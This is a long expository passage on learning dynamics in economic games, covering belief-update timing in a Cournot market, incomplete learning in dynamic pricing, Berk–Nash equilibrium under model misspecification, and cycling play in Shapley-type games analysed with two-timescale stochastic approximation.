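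For waits between 2 and 87 stages, (1 − w)/w is an upper bound on the probability of ending at the wrong fixed point. Batches that overshoot let the belief escape from below 1/2, and the average odds cannot rise. For waits of 88 or more stages, the probability is zero unless the belief starts at exactly 1/2. The belief still converges by the martingale argument, and since it cannot converge to 1/2, it converges to the truth.

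The critical wait depends on the market through κ, the difference between the two predicted average prices per unit of L, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Since s = κ√n, the critical wait is 2.42/κ². In the example, κ is 1/6. With the noise variance of 0.5 that Wu and colleagues use in the 2020 version, the critical wait falls to about 44 stages. If the firms' output reacts more weakly to their belief, κ is smaller and the platform has to wait longer.

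If the waits grow without limit, they eventually exceed any critical value, so the firms reach the wrong fixed point with probability 0. To prove this, we also have to account for the average effect of the evidence in a batch, −nL²/72, which might matter when n is large. If L converged to zero, its changes would too, so √n · L would have to become small. The average effect would then be negligible compared with the random variation, and L would grow by a typical factor of about 0.53s per update, so it could not converge to zero.

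For example, suppose that the waits double and that L is 0.001 when the wait reaches 1,024 stages, so w is within 0.0003 of 1/2. The next five updates typically multiply L by 2.8, 4, 5.7, 8 and 11, so after about 32,000 stages L is no longer small. If the platform kept the wait at 100 stages, L would grow by only about 5% per update, but the same escape would typically take about 15,000 stages. Doubling the waits is slower in this case because each long wait delays the firms' response to the information already in the prices. But with a fixed wait, the platform has to know that 100 stages are enough.

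Suppose a run of misleading prices moves the evidence from w = 0.6 towards 1/2. If the firms receive the new belief at once, they reduce their output towards 1/2 each, and the prices that could correct the mistake become less informative. If they have to wait for the new belief, they continue to produce 0.52 each, so prices remain as informative as before and usually move the evidence part of the way back. If they do not, the belief lands on the other side of 1/2, far enough away that the firms' output is informative again.

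### Small steps instead of long waits

The platform could also slow the belief by giving each price less weight, for example by raising the probability of each price under each curve to a power η below 1 before applying Bayes' rule. With η = 0.1, each price changes the log odds by a tenth of the usual amount.

The odds are then no longer a martingale, but their tenth power is, because raising the modified factor to the tenth power gives back the usual one. Firms that start above 1/2 therefore end at the wrong fixed point with probability of about

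((1 − w)/w)^(1/η).

From w = 0.6, this is (2/3)^10, or 1.7%. For smaller η, the probability goes to zero from any starting belief above 1/2.

If the belief starts below 1/2, it never reaches the truth, even with small steps. It moves in the right direction but slows down as it approaches 1/2 and never crosses it. Starting from w = 0.4 with η = 0.1, it reaches only about 0.48 after 10,000 stages.

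| How the platform updates | Ends at the wrong fixed point from w = 0.9 | From w = 0.6 | From w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every stage, full Bayes' rule | 11% | 67% | nearly 100% |
| Full Bayes' rule, waits that grow without limit | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Every stage, likelihoods to the power 0.1 | less than one in a billion | 1.7% | nearly 100% |

As the steps shrink, the belief follows the differential equation dL/dt = −D more closely. Since D is never negative, L never rises under this equation, so w never falls. The point w = 1/2 is a rest point that attracts from below and repels from above. With a single price per update and full weight, noise can push the belief from 0.6 back down to 1/2. Small steps remove most of this noise, which helps when the belief is above 1/2. When the belief is below 1/2, it can get past 1/2 only by overshooting, and small steps make that even less likely.

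Borkar's theorem does not rule out this outcome, because it requires the slow variable to have a single rest point and this equation has two. Firms that start at 0.4 always learn the truth with one kind of slow belief and practically never do with the other, although strategies have time to settle in both cases.

### A single seller with the same problem

Incomplete learning can occur with only one firm. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies a seller who offers a price to each customer in turn, as lenders do with car loans. The probability of a sale follows one of two demand curves. After each customer, the seller applies Bayes' rule and then chooses the price with the highest expected profit from the next customer. Harrison and colleagues call this policy myopic because the seller ignores what a price might reveal for later sales.

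In their linear example, the probability of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. The best prices are 0.78 for the first curve and 1.33 for the second. The curves cross at a price of 1, where half the customers buy in either case, and the myopic seller charges 1 when the probability of the second curve is 2/3. Harrison and colleagues prove that with linear curves the belief can never jump over such a value, because a single sale or refusal provides too little evidence. The barrier is therefore exact here, while in the Cournot game with normal noise it is approximate.

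They then use the same martingale argument to calculate the probability of getting stuck. Let q be the seller's initial probability for the second curve and q̂ the belief at which learning stops. If q is below q̂ and the first curve is true, the probability is

q(1 − q̂) / (q̂(1 − q)).

With q̂ = 1/2 and q = 1 − w, this is (1 − w)/w, the same as for the two firms. If the second curve is true, a seller who starts below q̂ always gets stuck. In the linear example, a seller who starts at q = 1/2 therefore gets stuck half the time under the first curve and always under the second.

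Unlike the firms, the seller always loses by this. Harrison and colleagues measure the loss against a seller who knows the true curve, and express it as the number of customers whose profit is lost. In simulations with the linear example, the loss was about 27 customers' profit after 500 customers, and it continued to grow in proportion to the number of customers.

The formula for the critical wait also applies approximately to this seller. In the linear example, κ is about 0.16, which gives a critical batch of roughly a hundred customers. A seller who revised the price less often than once per critical batch would not settle at the uninformative price. Harrison and colleagues do not consider revising the price this infrequently.

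A jump in the seller's response can prevent the problem. In a second example, two S-shaped *logit* demand curves cross at a price of 0.95. Expected profit peaks at two different prices, and when the probability of the second curve passes 0.54, the best price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12. The seller therefore never charges 0.95, always receives informative responses, and finds the true curve exponentially fast. Its loss levels off at about the profit from four customers. Continuous responses help in convergence proofs, but in this problem they let the belief approach a point where learning stops.

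Rothschild showed in 1974, as Harrison and colleagues recall, that even a seller who plans optimally for an infinite future may never learn the demand curve if later profits count for less than earlier ones. Experiments cost money now and pay off later, so a seller who discounts the future may rationally stop experimenting.

The problem can also arise with more than two candidates. In *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017), a decision maker estimates an unknown sensitivity and acts each time as if the estimate were exact. With positive probability, the estimates converge to an uninformative value that can differ from the truth.

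### Experiments

Harrison and colleagues propose two remedies. In the first, the seller never charges a price within a certain distance of the uninformative one. In the second, the seller follows the myopic policy but switches to a fixed experimental price whenever the belief is close to q̂. Both keep the total loss below a constant, however many customers arrive.

That constant depends on how far the seller keeps prices from the uninformative price. In the linear example, where the uninformative price is 1, excluding prices between 0.95 and 1.05 led to a loss of about 40 customers' profit after 10,000 customers. Excluding prices between 0.8 and 1.2 reduced the loss to about 7. The second remedy did better still, with a loss of about 4 after 2,000 customers when the seller charged an experimental price of 0.5 whenever the belief was within 0.3 of q̂. When the experimental price was 1, the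 loss was between 113 and 144, depending on the range of beliefs in which the seller used it.

A seller can learn about demand with few price changes. *Dynamic Pricing and Demand Learning with Limited Price Experimentation* (Cheung and colleagues, 2017) considers a seller who knows that the demand curve belongs to a finite set but may change the price at most m times during T periods. The paper's policy keeps the expected loss, compared with a seller who knows the curve, within a constant multiple of the number obtained by taking the logarithm of T m times in succession. For a million periods, taking the logarithm once gives 13.8, twice gives 2.6, and three times gives about 1. Intuitively, the chance of confusing two curves falls exponentially with the number of customers who see an informative price, so a short test at such a price is usually enough. The online marketplace Groupon used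 a version of the policy, and a field study there found significant effects on revenue and bookings.

The seller in that model deliberately chooses an informative price, whereas the two Cournot firms that wait long between updates depend on equilibrium output being at least slightly informative for every belief other than 1/2.

For the two firms, the local exploration that Wu and colleagues recommend is enough, because the two curves predict different prices whenever total output differs from 1. Suppose one firm varies its output at random by 0.1 in either direction. The predicted prices then differ by 0.2, which gives a KL divergence of 0.02 per stage. Even if the firms otherwise kept to an output of 1/2 each, the odds on the false curve would typically fall tenfold every 115 stages. The odds actually fall faster, because the equilibrium output becomes more informative as the belief moves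 away from 1/2.

Exploration can also fade over time, as long as the squares of the deviations add up to infinity. Total evidence is then unlimited, and the firms learn the truth with probability 1 under all three ways of updating in the table. If the sum is finite, exploration provides only limited evidence and the firms can still get stuck.

But a firm would probably not explore voluntarily. Varying output by 0.1 reduces its average profit per stage only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.49, but once the platform publishes the result, both firms move to the equilibrium of the true game, where each earns 0.44. A firm that secretly knew the true demand curve could produce 0.75 and earn 0.56, but the platform observes total output and the price, and at a total of 1.25 the odds on the false curve would typically fall tenfold within about 18 stages. Two patient firms would therefore have good reason not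 to explore, and only their customers would gain if they did.

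## Players whose candidate models are all wrong

The two firms in the Cournot market had the true demand curve among their candidate models, but real players often lack the true model. For example, a firm may fit a straight line to a curved demand function, or a driver may ignore the effect of traffic on travel times. Economists call such models *misspecified*. Beliefs based on them may not converge, even if every player applies Bayes' rule correctly.

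### What happens to the odds

Let p be the true density of the outcomes and f_A and f_B the densities under two candidates. On average, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on B against A by

∫ p(y) · f_B(y) / f_A(y) dy.

If A is true, p cancels f_A and the average is 1, as in the martingale argument for the platform. If neither candidate is true, the average can be any positive number.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a player considers only 50% and 90% possible. Heads multiplies the odds on 90% by 1.8, and tails multiplies them by 0.2. The expected odds therefore grow by 16% per toss, but in a typical long run the odds shrink by about 25% per toss because 50% fits the data better. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) points out that the player's beliefs are a martingale under the probabilities that the player assigns to the data. But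 the data come from a different distribution, so the martingale convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that the beliefs converge.

Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, even if every candidate is wrong, the belief concentrates on the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, provided the observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution. The probability of every other candidate falls exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference between its divergence and the smallest one. For the 90% candidate, this rate is 0.29 per toss.

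In 2023, Frick, Iijima and Ishii recovered part of the martingale method by taking powers of the odds. The square root of the odds on 90% falls by 1.6% per toss on average, so it converges much as a non-negative martingale does. The method requires the same power to work for all the actions that players take near the belief in question.

If two candidates fit equally well, Berk's theorem does not determine which one the belief will favour. Suppose the coin is fair and the candidates put the probability of heads at 25% and 75%. Each toss then moves the log odds up or down by 1.1 with equal probability, and the belief swings forever between near-certainty of one candidate and near-certainty of the other. If the player instead moves only a small fraction of the way to the belief given by Bayes' rule after each toss, the belief drifts on average towards equal weight on the two candidates, which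 gives the correct prediction for the coin. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) studies where such beliefs spend their time as the fraction shrinks to zero.

### Berk–Nash equilibrium

In a game, the best-fitting candidate depends on what people do. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, which *Econometrica* published in 2016, define an equilibrium for this situation. A strategy profile σ is a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if each player has a belief such that

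- the player's strategy is a best response under that belief, and
- the belief gives positive probability only to candidates s that minimise the KL divergence from the truth, averaged over the actions in σ.

Nash equilibrium has the same first condition, but its second condition requires correct beliefs. At the fixed points of Wu and colleagues, every candidate that remains possible has a divergence of zero. Here the smallest divergence can be positive, so players may keep seeing data that none of their candidates explains well. If several candidates tie for the smallest divergence, their relative probabilities can keep changing, so a Berk–Nash equilibrium is not always a fixed point.

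Esponda and Pouzo's 2026 survey includes a game between overconfident partners. Player i chooses an effort aᵢ and receives y − c(aᵢ), where c is the cost of effort and

y = (α + a₁ + a₂ + a₁a₂) · θ + noise.

Let the cost be aᵢ², and let the true values of α (ability) and θ (the return on effort) both be 1. With correct beliefs, both partners choose an effort of 1 and earn 3 on average.

Now suppose that both are certain that α is 2, and learn only θ. At efforts of 1 they expect an output of 5 and get 4, so they conclude that θ is 0.8 and reduce their efforts to 0.67. The lower effort makes their mistaken α a larger part of expected output, and the best-fitting θ falls to 0.74. If beliefs move only after efforts have settled, learning still converges, but the misspecification shifts the end point to θ = 0.70 and efforts of 0.54, where each partner earns 2.1.

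Esponda and Pouzo proved that every finite game has at least one Berk–Nash equilibrium, and that if behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium. Conversely, they can guarantee convergence to any given equilibrium, but only if players make mistakes that fade with time.

### Nyarko's monopolist

Behaviour need not converge. Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, gave the first example, a monopolist who never settles on a price. In Esponda and Pouzo's version, the monopolist can charge 2 or 10 and sells on average 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. The monopolist believes that average sales are α − β · price, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. The true averages require α = 42 and β = 4, which are outside these ranges.

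If the monopolist always charges 2, the best-fitting line is 40 − 3 · price. This line predicts sales of 10 units at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100 instead of 68, so the monopolist switches to 10. But only 2 units sell at that price, for a revenue of 20. Every line that fits this observation predicts a revenue of at least 53 at a price of 2, so the monopolist switches back.

The only Berk–Nash equilibrium is a mixture that uses the high price one time in 36. The best-fitting line is then 40 − (10/3) · price, which predicts a revenue of 66.7 at either price. It overstates sales at a price of 10 and understates them at 2, but the monopolist's average revenue is also 66.7, so the monopolist cannot detect the errors from the average.

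### Following how often players take each action

The monopolist never randomises, so the mixture needs another interpretation. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, interpret it as the long-run share of stages at which the monopolist charges each price. Let σₜ be the shares up to stage t. After t stages, a candidate's log-likelihood is about −t times its average divergence under σₜ, up to a term common to all candidates. The shares therefore determine which candidates the belief favours, whatever the order of past actions.

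The shares are a running average of the actions, as in fictitious play. The current action is a best response to candidates that nearly minimise the divergence under σₜ. On the clock that advances by 1/t at stage t, the shares therefore follow the differential inclusion

dσ/dt ∈ BR(σ) − σ,

where BR(σ) contains all best responses to beliefs on the best-fitting candidates, and all mixtures of these responses. The right-hand side is a set because at some beliefs the player is indifferent. The shares are the slow variable here. The belief can swing within a few stages of a change in which candidate fits best.

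For the monopolist, let σ be the share of stages at the high price. It changes at rate 1 − σ when it is below 1/36 and at rate −σ when it is above. After n stages at the high price of 10, the monopolist needs 35n stages at the low price to bring σ down to 1/36. Every path leads to 1/36, so σ converges with probability 1 although the price keeps changing.

Esponda and colleagues prove convergence to a set of shares if the set attracts uniformly. The same condition repaired the argument about rare updates. They need uniform attraction because the differential inclusion describes the actual process only over finite stretches of time, and the proof has to join many stretches.

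Even the shares can fail to converge. In another of their examples, a player chooses among three actions without realising that the choice affects the outcome. Frequent use of the first action makes the second look best, frequent use of the second makes the third look best, and frequent use of the third makes the first look best. The equal mixture is the only equilibrium, but it is unstable, and the shares circle around it forever. Because the shares change more slowly as play continues, each cycle takes longer than the last by a constant factor.

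If the candidates form an interval on a line, and exactly one of them fits best for each mixture of actions, the belief cannot circle in this way, because a single number cannot go round in a loop. Under mild further conditions, the belief converges with probability 1 even if the actions do not.

### When play settles on one action

*Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) shows that if a single player's action converges, the limit must satisfy a stronger condition, *uniform* Berk–Nash equilibrium. For each best-fitting candidate, the action must be optimal under some belief that includes only candidates that make the same predictions about that action as the best-fitting one. It is not enough for the action to be optimal under a belief that favours the right one among several tied candidates.

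In their example, a seller can charge 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. Buyers' valuations are spread evenly between 3 and 7, but the seller thinks the range is either 0 to 8 or 2 to 10. At a price of 5, half the buyers accept, whereas the two candidates predict 3/8 and 5/8, so they fit equally badly. The best price is 4 if the range is 0 to 8 and 5 if it is 2 to 10.

While the price is 5, the log odds between the ranges follow a random walk, so a run of refusals eventually convinces the seller that the low range is correct. The seller then charges 4. Three quarters of buyers accept, exactly as the high range predicts, so the seller soon returns to 5. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that the price never settles, although 5 is the only Berk–Nash equilibrium. If the seller considers one customer at a time, the visits to 4 are short and the average time between them is infinite, so the share of customers offered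 a price of 4 tends to zero.

An action is a *uniformly strict* equilibrium if it is the only best response under every belief on the best-fitting candidates. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that this property is equivalent to a form of stability, in which play converges to the action with probability as close to 1 as desired if the player's starting belief gives enough weight to candidates that nearly fit best. The result also covers players who experiment to improve their future payoffs.

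More than one action may have the property. In another of their examples, a firm produces 1 or 2 units and a rival responds to its choice. The rival produces 2 units with probability 2/3 if the firm produces 1, and with probability 1/3 if the firm produces 2. The firm thinks the rival's choice is independent of its own. If the firm produces a units and the rival produces y, the firm earns a(4.5 − a − y), which averages 1.83 when it produces 1 unit and 2.33 when it produces 2. A firm that produces 1 unit sees the rival produce 2 units two thirds of the time, calculates that producing 2 itself would earn only 1.67, and keeps producing 1. Both outputs are possible long-run outcomes for any initial belief that rules out neither.

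Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) proved convergence for continuous actions when a single number summarises the belief. Esponda and Pouzo's survey describes another test, which does not require continuous actions. It repeatedly deletes actions, keeping only those that are optimal for candidate models that fit best under some mixture of the remaining actions. With probability 1, every action that players take infinitely often survives, so play converges if only one survives. In Nyarko's example, both prices survive.

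### Several misspecified players

Similar results hold in games, but each player's data also depend on what the other misspecified players do. In 2023, Ba and Gindin proved convergence for overconfident partners like those above by showing that the combined update of efforts and beliefs is a contraction. With the numbers used here, any two values of θ below 1 lead to best-fitting values less than a third as far apart.

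In *Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games* (Zhu and Han, 2026), each agent observes a noisy sum of the neighbours' influences and models it as θᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is a simple quantity such as the average action of a few neighbours. The agents respond fully at every stage, while their estimates θᵢ change by small, shrinking steps. Zhu and Han state that beliefs and actions converge with probability 1 to a unique Berk–Nash equilibrium if, roughly, mutual responses weaken as they travel through the network.

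They also argue that ignoring some neighbours leads agents away from the Nash equilibrium, but this does not follow from their definitions. Unless θᵢ is restricted or zᵢ is zero, θᵢzᵢ can match the average influence at the resting point. The agent then responds to the correct value, so the resting point is the Nash equilibrium.

Players can also be wrong about one another. *Misspecified Bayesian Learning by Strategic Players* (Murooka and Yamamoto, 2021) gives a condition for convergence when players have biased views of the world and of each other's biases. *Bayesian Learning When Players Are Misspecified about Others* (Murooka and Yamamoto, 2025) considers players who overestimate how much others share their views, and shows that in a class of games an arbitrarily small bias of this kind prevents correct learning.

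Recent work also varies the assumptions about how players decide. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) extends Berk–Nash equilibrium to general decision rules, and *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies players who know their models may be wrong and guard against it.

### Two wrong models and two kinds of slow belief

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) classifies what can happen with two candidate models and two actions. The player uses Thompson sampling, drawing a model at random according to the current belief and taking the best action for it. If the best action for each model produces evidence for that model, the belief settles on one of the two at random. If one model fits better under both actions, the belief converges to that model. If the best action for each model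 produces evidence against that model, as for Nyarko's monopolist, the belief fluctuates forever, with a stable long-run distribution.

The following example, constructed here, is of the last kind and shows what a slow belief does to it. A town has two identical roads, north and south. The navigation app considers two candidates:

- A: the north road is one minute faster, whatever the traffic.
- B: the south road is one minute faster, whatever the traffic.

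In fact, if everyone takes one road, it is five minutes slower than the other. The app records the difference between the two travel times each day, with normal noise whose standard deviation is 10 minutes. If it records the north road as d minutes slower, the log odds on A against B change by −d/50. Everyone takes the road that the app considers faster. On average, the log odds fall by 0.1 on a day when everyone takes the north road and rise by 0.1 when everyone takes the south road. Strategies settle in one stage under any belief, so only the timing of the belief updates matters.

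When drivers update every day, the log odds are pulled towards 0 from both sides and usually stay within a few tenths of it. Drivers take each road on about half of the days. This is the Berk–Nash equilibrium in the sense of Esponda and colleagues, although everybody is on the slower road each day.

Suppose that players update their beliefs every 100 days and the log odds of A start at +1, and ignore the noise. Everyone takes the north road for the first 100 days, which lowers the log odds by 10, to −9. The next 100 days on the south road bring them back to +1. The belief in A therefore swings between 73% and about 0.01%. Noise shifts both ends of the swing over time, but they remain about 10 apart in log odds, and each road still gets about half of the days.

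*Gaps that double.* Now let the first wait last 100 days and each later wait twice as long as the one before.

| Day of update | Log odds on A | Road until the next update | Share of days on the north road by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | north | 100% |
| 100 | −9 | south | 33% |
| 300 | +11 | north | 71% |
| 700 | −29 | south | 33% |
| 1,500 | +51 | north | 68% |
| 3,100 | −109 | south | 33% |

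The share oscillates between one third and two thirds forever, because each wait makes up about half of all the days up to its end. In the rescaled time that Esponda and colleagues use, each wait lasts log 2, or 0.69 units, however late it comes. Their theorem requires the belief to reflect the current shares, but here the belief lags them by up to 0.69 units.

The behavior of the shares depends on the ratio between successive update days. If the app updates on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the ratio tends to 1 and the share converges to one half. If it updates on days 1, 2, 6, 24 and so on (the factorials), the ratio grows without limit and the share swings ever closer to 0 and 1. The belief does not converge under either schedule. A wait of g days produces evidence of about 0.1g, so as the waits grow, the app alternates between near-certainty of A and near-certainty of B.

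Suppose instead that the app updates every day but multiplies the evidence by a step size of n^(−0.6) on day n. Starting from +1, the log odds get close to 0 after about 50 days, and their fluctuations then shrink to zero. The belief converges to 50%, and the drivers again use each road on half of the days.

The difference affects travel times if drivers respond smoothly, for example if the share who take the north road equals the belief in A. With small steps, Borkar's theorem applies once we confine the log odds to a bounded range. Half the drivers then take each road every day, and the two roads are equally fast. With regular updates at full weight, the log odds shrink towards 0 on average only if the waits between updates are shorter than 40 days. As the waits grow without limit, almost everyone ends up on the same road between updates, and that road is five minutes slower than the other.

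Beliefs that move in small steps thus behave differently in the long run from beliefs that are updated rarely, as in the Cournot market, but here the small steps do better. Rare updates overshoot, which helped the belief reach the true model in the Cournot market. Here no candidate model is true, and overshooting keeps the belief from settling at the mixture that fits the data best.

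## Strategies that cycle or can settle in several places

Small belief steps and long waits both give strategies time to settle, but neither helps if strategies never settle under a fixed belief or can settle in more than one place.

### Play that goes round in a circle

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose each player best-responds to the other's last action, and both move at the same time. From heads–heads, player 1 stays with heads and player 2 switches to tails. Player 1 then switches to tails, player 2 switches back to heads, player 1 does the same, and the four outcomes repeat forever.

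A belief that moves in tiny steps hardly changes during one round of four stages, so only the average of the four outcomes affects it. In matching pennies this average happens to look like the equilibrium, in which both players toss their coins and every outcome has probability 1/4. Leslie (2010), in *Generalised weakened fictitious play and random belief learning*, gives a less symmetric game:

| | Left | Right |
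|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 2 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, player 1 chooses top with probability 2/3, player 2 chooses left with probability 1/3, and each earns 2/3 on average. Simultaneous best responses again cycle through the four cells, but now each player earns 3/4 on average. Suppose player 1 slowly updates an estimate of its average payoff and leaves if that estimate settles below 0.7, the payoff per stage available elsewhere. The estimate converges to 0.75, so player 1 stays. A modeller who assumed equilibrium play would wrongly predict that player 1 leaves.

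### Averaging over the fast variable

In his 2024 paper, Borkar extends his theorem to fast variables that do not settle. He replaces the rest point λ(y) with an *invariant distribution*, a probability distribution over x that the fast equation preserves. If we draw x from this distribution and let it move under the fast equation for any length of time, it still has the same distribution. Examples include a distribution that puts all its probability on a rest point and the long-run distribution along a cycle.

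Let J(y) be the set of all invariant distributions of dx/dt = h(x, y) for a fixed y. The slow variable then follows the differential inclusion

dy/dt ∈ { average of g(x, y) with x drawn from η, for η in J(y) }.

Borkar proves that, with probability 1, y approaches an internally chain transitive set of this inclusion. The proof uses an arbitrary smooth function f of the strategies. While the slow clock advances by one unit, the fast clock advances by about a(n)/b(n) units, which grows without limit. The strategies are bounded, so f(x) can change only by a bounded amount in that time, and its average rate of change on the fast clock tends to zero. Only invariant distributions make this average zero for every f.

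J(y) may contain several distributions, some of which never occur in practice. Suppose the strategies of two groups of commuters spiral towards a circle of radius 0.2 around the equilibrium, unless they start exactly at the equilibrium. Crowding adds 100u² minutes to a journey, where u is the first group's deviation from equilibrium, and an app slowly estimates the average delay. The delay is 0 at the equilibrium and averages 2 minutes on the circle. Staying at the equilibrium and moving around the circle each give an invariant distribution, as does any mixture of the two, so the theorem implies only that the estimate ends up between 0 and 2. Ordinary noise would push the commuters off the unstable equilibrium, and the estimate would go to 2. Borkar hoped that the theory of small random disturbances would rule out such irrelevant distributions in general, but he leaves the question open because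 the noise in these recursions shrinks as fast as the steps, which is too fast for the standard results to apply.

Players who switch between a few actions do not follow a smooth equation. Karmakar and Bhatnagar (2015), in *Two Timescale Stochastic Approximation with Controlled Markov noise and Off-policy Temporal Difference*, offer a way to include them by extending the theorem with Markov noise to chains that have several long-run distributions. If players respond to the last stage with smoothed best responses, the current pair of actions is a Markov chain, so one can treat the cycle in matching pennies as noise and let the belief follow the average. The fast variable must still approach a single point λ(y), which Karmakar and Bhatnagar call their most important assumption.

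Yaji and Bhatnagar (2016), in *Stochastic Recursive Inclusions in two timescales with non-additive iterate dependent Markov noise*, also allow the direction of movement to be a set, as it is for sharp best responses at a tie. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies their theorem to a slow payoff estimate. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the original condition of one globally stable rest point for every y. Its advance is to prove that the variables stay bounded, by showing that the largest value the slow variable has reached so far limits the size of the fast one.

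### Shapley's game

Players in fictitious play respond to the whole record of the other's actions, which smooths out short cycles. Leslie lists the games in which these records are known to converge to equilibrium: zero-sum games, potential games, and almost all two-player games in which one player has only two actions. Even in these games, the actions themselves may keep cycling. In *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play*, Swenson, Kar and Xavier let players gradually shift from best-responding to imitating their own records. At stage t a player best-responds with probability t^(−r), where r is between 0 and 1/2, and otherwise draws an action at random from the record of their own earlier best responses. The players' strategies then converge as well, provided the records would converge in ordinary fictitious play. With r = 0.4, the probability of best-responding falls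 to about 0.4% by the millionth stage.

In 1964 Shapley, in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, published a game in which even the records do not converge. Player 1 wants to choose the same number as player 2, who wants to choose a different one:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number with probability 1/3 and earn 1/3 on average. Suppose fictitious play starts with both choosing 1. Player 2 notices that player 1 keeps choosing 1 and moves to 3, and player 1 eventually follows. Player 2 then moves to 2 and later back to 1, with player 1 following each time, so play cycles through the outcomes 11, 13, 33, 32, 22 and 21.

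Each run of one outcome has to outweigh the record from earlier runs. Apart from ties, the length of a run is the sum of the lengths of the runs one and three before it, as in 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 13. The ratio of successive run lengths tends to 1.466, the real solution of θ³ = θ² + 1, so a full round of six runs takes about ten times as long as the one before. The share of stages at which a player has chosen a given number swings between 13% and 59% forever. Shapley showed that the same happens in a class of games whose payoffs have a similar order, whatever the rule for breaking ties.

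Whether a belief averages over this cycle depends on its step size. Fictitious play has steps of 1/n, and if time is measured by adding up these steps, all six runs take equally long, about 0.38 units. A belief that also has steps of 1/n follows the swings, but one with steps of 1/(n log n) is slow enough to average over them, giving each of the six outcomes a weight of 1/6. In each of these outcomes one player gets 1 and the other gets 0, so both average 1/2. Both players do better in the cycle than at the equilibrium, because the cycle avoids the three outcomes in which neither gets anything.

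*On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* shows that fictitious play in general cannot converge cyclically to an equilibrium in which both players mix more than two actions. However, Ganzfried (2022) found in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* that it reached equilibrium about a third of the time in a representative game of Shapley's class when players started from random mixed strategies. For both results to hold, either Ganzfried's game must be an exception to the general rule, or play must have approached equilibrium without a regular cycle.

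Human players also cycle, but less regularly. In *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, fixed pairs of subjects played one of two 3×3 games, each with a unique mixed equilibrium. Theory predicted that the equilibrium would be stable under learning in one game and unstable in the other if payoffs were high enough. The subjects cycled strongly, yet their average play was close to equilibrium in every treatment. If their runs had kept lengthening, as in Shapley's game, the averages would have stayed away from equilibrium, so subjects probably gave less weight to the distant past than fictitious play does.

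### Settling in more than one place

Cycles can also arise when strategies converge under every static belief. Suppose a group of friends meets at one of two cafés. Let q measure how strongly they lean towards the north café, with negative values for the south café, and let y be an app's estimate of how much better the north café is. The friends enjoy company, so a lean in either direction reinforces itself up to a point. If they follow the slope of the payoff q²/2 − q⁴/4 + yq, then

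q' = q − q³ + y.

The app mistakes queues for poor service. It lowers its estimate of whichever café the friends use, so on the slow clock

y' = −q.

For every fixed y, q converges. If y is above 0.385 or below −0.385, there is one resting point. Between those values there are three, and only the outer two are stable. With y = 0, for example, the friends end up at q = 1 or q = −1, depending on where they start.

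When y is also allowed to move, it falls while the friends are in the north, and their preference for the north weakens. At y = −0.385 the northern resting point merges with the unstable one and disappears, and the friends move south. The app then lowers its estimate of the south café until the southern resting point disappears at y = 0.385.

| Part of the loop | Estimate y | Lean q |
|---|---|---|
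| In the north café | falls from 0.385 to −0.385 | falls from 1.155 to 0.577 |
| Move to the south | −0.385 | jumps from 0.577 to −1.155 |
| In the south café | rises from −0.385 to 0.385 | rises from −1.155 to −0.577 |
| Move to the north | 0.385 | jumps from −0.577 to 1.155 |

The equations are a form of the oscillator that Balthasar van der Pol studied in electrical circuits in the 1920s. Their only fixed point, at q = 0 and y = 0, lies on the unstable branch. A full loop takes 1.61 units of slow time. With b(n) = 1/n, the total number of stages played grows fivefold with each loop.

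The quasi-static argument fails here because the belief alone does not determine where the friends are. At y = 0 they are in the north if y has been falling and in the south if it has been rising. Borkar's inclusion still applies but is of little help because, for y between −0.385 and 0.385, it contains both directions of movement and all mixtures of them. It therefore allows y to stop anywhere in this interval as well as to go back and forth.

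Waiting longer between updates doesn't help either. Even if the app always waits until the friends have settled exactly at a resting point before changing y by −0.1q, they still go round the loop.

Having several resting points is not a problem if the belief never forces the strategies to jump from one to another. If the app corrected for queues and y converged to 0.1, the friends would settle at q = 1.05 or q = −0.95. Karmakar and Bhatnagar prove a convergence theorem for such cases. It requires the fast variable to eventually stay in a closed and bounded set of points from which it would reach λ(y) whatever the value of y. They note that this is much stronger than the usual condition that the variable returns to such a set infinitely often. No such set exists in the original café example because the northern resting point disappears when y falls below −0.385.

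### Why Bayesian beliefs escape

If the app's estimate were a Bayesian belief whose candidates included the truth, the friends would eventually stay at one café. The odds of such a belief are a martingale and converge whatever strategies the friends use. To keep the friends moving between the cafés, the belief would have to cross an interval of fixed width infinitely often, which a convergent sequence cannot do.

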